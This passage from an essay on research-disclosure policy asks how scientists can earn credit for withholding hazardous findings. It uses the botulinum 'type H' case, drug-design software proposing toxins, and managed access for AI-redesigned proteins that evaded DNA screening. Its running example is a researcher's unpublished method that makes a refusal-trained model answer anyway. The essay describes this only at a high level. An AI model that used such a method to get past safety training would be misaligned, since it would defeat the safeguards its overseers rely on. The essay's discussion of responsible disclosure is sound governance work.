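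In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed that AI companies keep hazardous papers in an encrypted private repository. A company's researchers would write the paper as usual, time-stamp it and add a short "security statement" explaining why they had not published it. If another team later published the same finding or a similar enough one, the company would release the stored paper and the statement. If nobody did so within a set time, the researchers could choose to publish anyway.

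This protects priority, and the security statement would give the researchers some credit for restraint. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the two teams would probably have to share the citations and press coverage. Somebody would also have to decide which findings were similar enough. That could be difficult, because outsiders still cannot tell how closely DeepSeek's training method resembles the one OpenAI used for o1.

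The repository would do little for Mara while she was looking for a job. She could show the committee a time stamp, but the paper would remain locked until a rival published or the time ran out. The longer nobody else found her method, the longer she would wait, even though the delay would suggest the finding had been hard to make. She would also benefit if a rival published something dangerous, an awkward incentive for someone who knew enough to drop hints.

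Releasing Mara's paper at that point might not be safe either. If the rival had described a weak version of the method and her paper contained a strong one, releasing it would add to the harm. A reviewer would first need to compare the two papers, and perhaps release only what the rival had already made public.

### Outside reviewers and what they could sign

Someone other than the finder also has to test the result, as cleared colleagues in the weapons laboratories could do for classified reports. Mara's company could ask a few outsiders to sign confidentiality agreements and try her method on a model that anyone can download, and they could find out fairly quickly whether it worked. Outside security firms already do something similar when they check the software flaws that Anthropic's models find.

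Wasil and colleagues also want each company to have a review board with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would judge whether publication was too risky, so it could help show whether withholding a finding was justified. But Wasil and colleagues worry that board members, as employees, might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper that the company's leaders wanted to publish. A university would also expect them to speak well of a colleague. Outsiders with reputations of their own would make better witnesses.

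The outsiders could then send the hiring committee a letter like this: "In March 2025 Mara recorded a finding about the security of language models. We reproduced it without her help. We rank it among the five most important of the 40 withheld findings we have reviewed. We agreed that publishing it would have done more harm than good."

Hiring committees already rely on confidential letters from referees, so they would not have to do anything very new. The ranking would be the most useful part, since a committee that cannot read the work needs something to compare it with. The letter would give Mara career credit but hardly any recognition. She would need her company's permission, which it might refuse if she was leaving for a competitor, so her contract should promise such letters from the beginning.

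Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. In an example from Wasil and colleagues, each person who knows a secret has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping it. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. (They give 60 per cent, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks it.) If ten people at Mara's company know her method, the chance is about 5 per cent, and five outside reviewers would raise it to about 7. The 99.5 per cent is only an illustration, and people do not leak independently. But judging by this calculation, a company worried about reviewers should probably first count how many of its own staff can open the file.

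### Pay, prizes and a date for release

Szilard wanted to pay young physicists for withholding their results. AI companies can do the same with bonuses, which carry little risk of a leak because no one outside has to be told. But a university would learn from a bonus only that Mara's employer had been pleased with her. A named award would be better evidence, particularly if the company published the winners and the standard they had to meet.

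A prize for restraint would revive Breit's promise to acknowledge the fission physicists' public spirit, but the judges would have to check that a paper hadn't been withheld merely to protect trade secrets. Mara could help by filing her own recommendation, with reasons, before anyone reviewed the paper for commercial risk. If she recommended withholding it and the commercial reviewers then had no objection to publication, the judges could be fairly sure that she had given up a paper she could have published.

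A public prize would also identify her as someone who knows a dangerous secret, which is the coercion problem Gidney raised. The judges could wait until the method was public or harmless, but by then the university would have filled the post.

Publication after a fixed date is simpler. In the meantime, Mara could tell the committee that her paper was due in two months, and the committee could wait for it or ask the company to confirm the date. This helps her less if the company has agreed only to a review date, because it then has to reconsider its decision but can postpone publication year after year, as the US government can with patent secrecy orders. Mara would prefer a sunset clause, which would require the company to publish, but a company could not responsibly agree to one for a method that might still be dangerous when the date arrived.

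### Botulinum "type H"

Researchers can avoid some of this waiting by publishing the result and withholding only the details that would help someone do harm. This works better if other people can still check the claim.

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin, which they called type H, from a baby who had been ill with botulism. It was apparently the first new type in more than 40 years, and the team found that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to deposit a gene's sequence in a public database, but it printed the team's papers without one. The plan was to publish the sequence once there was an antitoxin, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University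 of Minnesota.

Officials and other scientists then struggled to get what they needed to test the claim. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) drew on emails released under California's public records law. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. Andreas Rummel, a botulinum researcher in Germany, repeatedly asked Arnon for the sequence without success, and said that even part of it would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the journal that nobody without access to the materials could judge whether the toxin was new.

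One of the journal's reviewers had foreseen this. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought the paper would have little value without it, and advised waiting a year or two, until there were countermeasures, and then publishing everything.

The claim weakened once other laboratories had the strain. In December 2014 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence, and GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked against the toxin. In June 2015 a paper by CDC and Wisconsin researchers described the toxin as a hybrid of two known types, and its lead author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that "type H" did not seem the right name. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, researchers renamed it, although antitoxins neutralise it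 less efficiently than they do the standard types.

The mistake seems to have been honest. Maslanka guessed that Arnon's team had used an older, possibly less potent antitoxin. Arnon's friend Leonard Smith, an Army scientist who had also asked for the strain, said that Arnon had acted from conviction.

Arnon's team earned two papers in a major journal, national news coverage and credit for the strain, but lost the claim to a new type. The correction came 14 months after publication, and in the meantime officials did not know whether their antitoxin would work. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, approved of redacting the papers but objected that nobody had shared the sequence in confidence, so other scientists had to work it out again. He suggested having a third party with no competing interest hold such data, or setting a date by which it must be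 released.

Wasil and colleagues present the case as a model of responsible withholding and write that the discoverers shared the sequence with colleagues to speed up work on an antitoxin. Rummel, Johnson and Keim all contradict this. An AI company adopting the arrangement should therefore use Keim's version, which gives qualified people the withheld part at the start.

### Toxic molecules from drug-design software

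In 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that software for designing medicines could also propose poisons. Two of the researchers worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the idea came up when organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak. According to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, the software proposed tens of thousands of molecules in six hours. It predicted that some would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The paper reported the result but left out the new molecules.

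"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under its four authors' names. It got a great deal of press attention, and researchers in chemistry, biosecurity and AI ethics have cited it since. The authors lost very little credit by withholding the list of toxic molecules, because their contribution was the warning that drug-discovery AI could also design poisons, and readers could understand that without seeing the list.

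It did leave the size of the danger uncertain, because the software had predicted the toxicity and nobody had measured it. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre". Readers could not settle the disagreement by examining the molecules, since the authors did not release them. Even the full list would not have settled it, because a chemist would have to make a molecule to find out whether it was as toxic as predicted, and nobody should make one for that purpose.

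The team therefore earned credit through partial publication for showing that the software could make such predictions, but the publication could not show that the predictions were true. Similarly, AI researchers who warn that a model has a dangerous ability may deserve full credit for finding that it produces alarming answers, even if they don't know whether those answers would work.

### Redesigned proteins under managed access

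The most careful attempt so far began in October 2023, when Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. Microsoft and its partners worked on the problem confidentially and told the wider industry about it in mid-2024, with the repairs ready. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that the repaired software was much better at catching the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

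In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that the first repair took a week or two and the first version of the paper took a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some advisers wanted everything published, while others warned against revealing the details. The team left out some of the sensitive material and explained why, but the peer reviewers at *Science* asked for it.

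The solution was *managed access*, which means publishing a result while releasing its hazardous details only to vetted applicants. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, holds the withheld data and code. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes how it works:

1. An applicant gives their identity, their affiliation and their reason for wanting the material.
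2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, with separate tiers for more and less hazardous material.
3. A successful applicant signs an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.
4. IBBIS can release material to everyone once the risk has gone down, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

The committee gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment so the arrangement could continue indefinitely. The company believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

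The team lost almost no credit. *Science* published the paper with 12 named authors in October 2025, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* lists all of them with their employers. Before then, a White House biosecurity official had called the discovery the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw unknown to defenders. The paper contained more data than the version the team had posted in December 2024. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said protein designers had found even the earlier version more convincing than other warnings about AI and biosecurity, because it included data.

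Other scientists can in principle repeat the work, but they have to ask permission first. IBBIS is less disinterested than the third party Keim wanted, because Alexanian helped write the paper and Microsoft paid for the arrangement. A rival trying to show that the team was wrong might reasonably prefer a committee with no connection to it. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues again left their data with IBBIS for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), which also cites a laboratory study that used harmless proteins to test how serious the threat was, with fairly reassuring results.

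Managed access is spreading slowly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from the security organisation NTI to apply similar tiers to biological AI tools themselves.

Mara could borrow both techniques. She could train a small model to refuse questions about cooking, then show that her method made it answer them. Her paper would report how little this cost and how well it worked, and vetted researchers could apply to read the method. This option would give the university committee the most evidence, because they could read her paper and see what others thought of it. It would also give her some recognition. But the manufacturers had repaired their screening software before *Science* published, whereas nobody has a repair for Mara's method. Attackers could learn from even a redacted paper that there was something worth looking for.

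### Objections to rewarding secrecy

If secrecy earns credit, companies and ambitious researchers with mediocre results will have another reason to exaggerate hazards. The best remedy is to give the same credit whether the reviewers decide to publish or to withhold. The ranking in Mara's letter would then depend on her finding's correctness and importance, and she would gain nothing by making it sound more frightening. A prize for restraint cannot be neutral in this way, so its judges should wait for an independent test of the hazard. In 2013 they could easily have given one to Arnon's team for restraint over a threat that looked much smaller two years later.

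Large laboratories would probably gain the most from any of these schemes, because they can afford reviewers, lawyers and endowments and have better connections. Horvitz and Wittmann dealt directly with the chief executives of two DNA manufacturers, which a graduate student with the same discovery could hardly have done. An independent organisation could partly offset this advantage by running the repository and the review for everyone, with the large companies paying most of the cost. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside body might eventually run their review boards. Applicants to IBBIS can also succeed without an institution behind them if they have a good explanation, and a credit scheme could follow the same rule. The student would then get a fair hearing, but would still lack a large laboratory's connections.

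Credit can also reveal that a secret exists, as Google's announcement did for its quantum circuits. A private letter to one hiring committee reveals much less than a public prize, especially if it describes the subject only in general terms. A company could also deposit all its internal reports in the repository, including the dull ones, so that a new entry would not be a sign that it had found something dangerous. These precautions work by keeping the audience small, so while they lasted, Mara would have to accept career credit instead of recognition.

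The most serious objection is that a scheme might reward claims nobody can check. Peer review did not prevent this with type H, since the problem was discovered only after other laboratories had the strain. Reviewers should therefore certify a finding as correct only if someone outside the finder's team has reproduced it. Reproducing a result is easier for much AI research than for a toxin, because a reviewer can run the code on a spare computer. If the finding concerns a model that only one company has, the company would have to give the reviewers access to it. Where a program can test the claim, a zero-knowledge proof could replace some of the reviewers' work. Where no safe test exists, as with the predicted toxicity of the molecules from 2022, the reviewers could certify only the names and the date, not whether the prediction was right.
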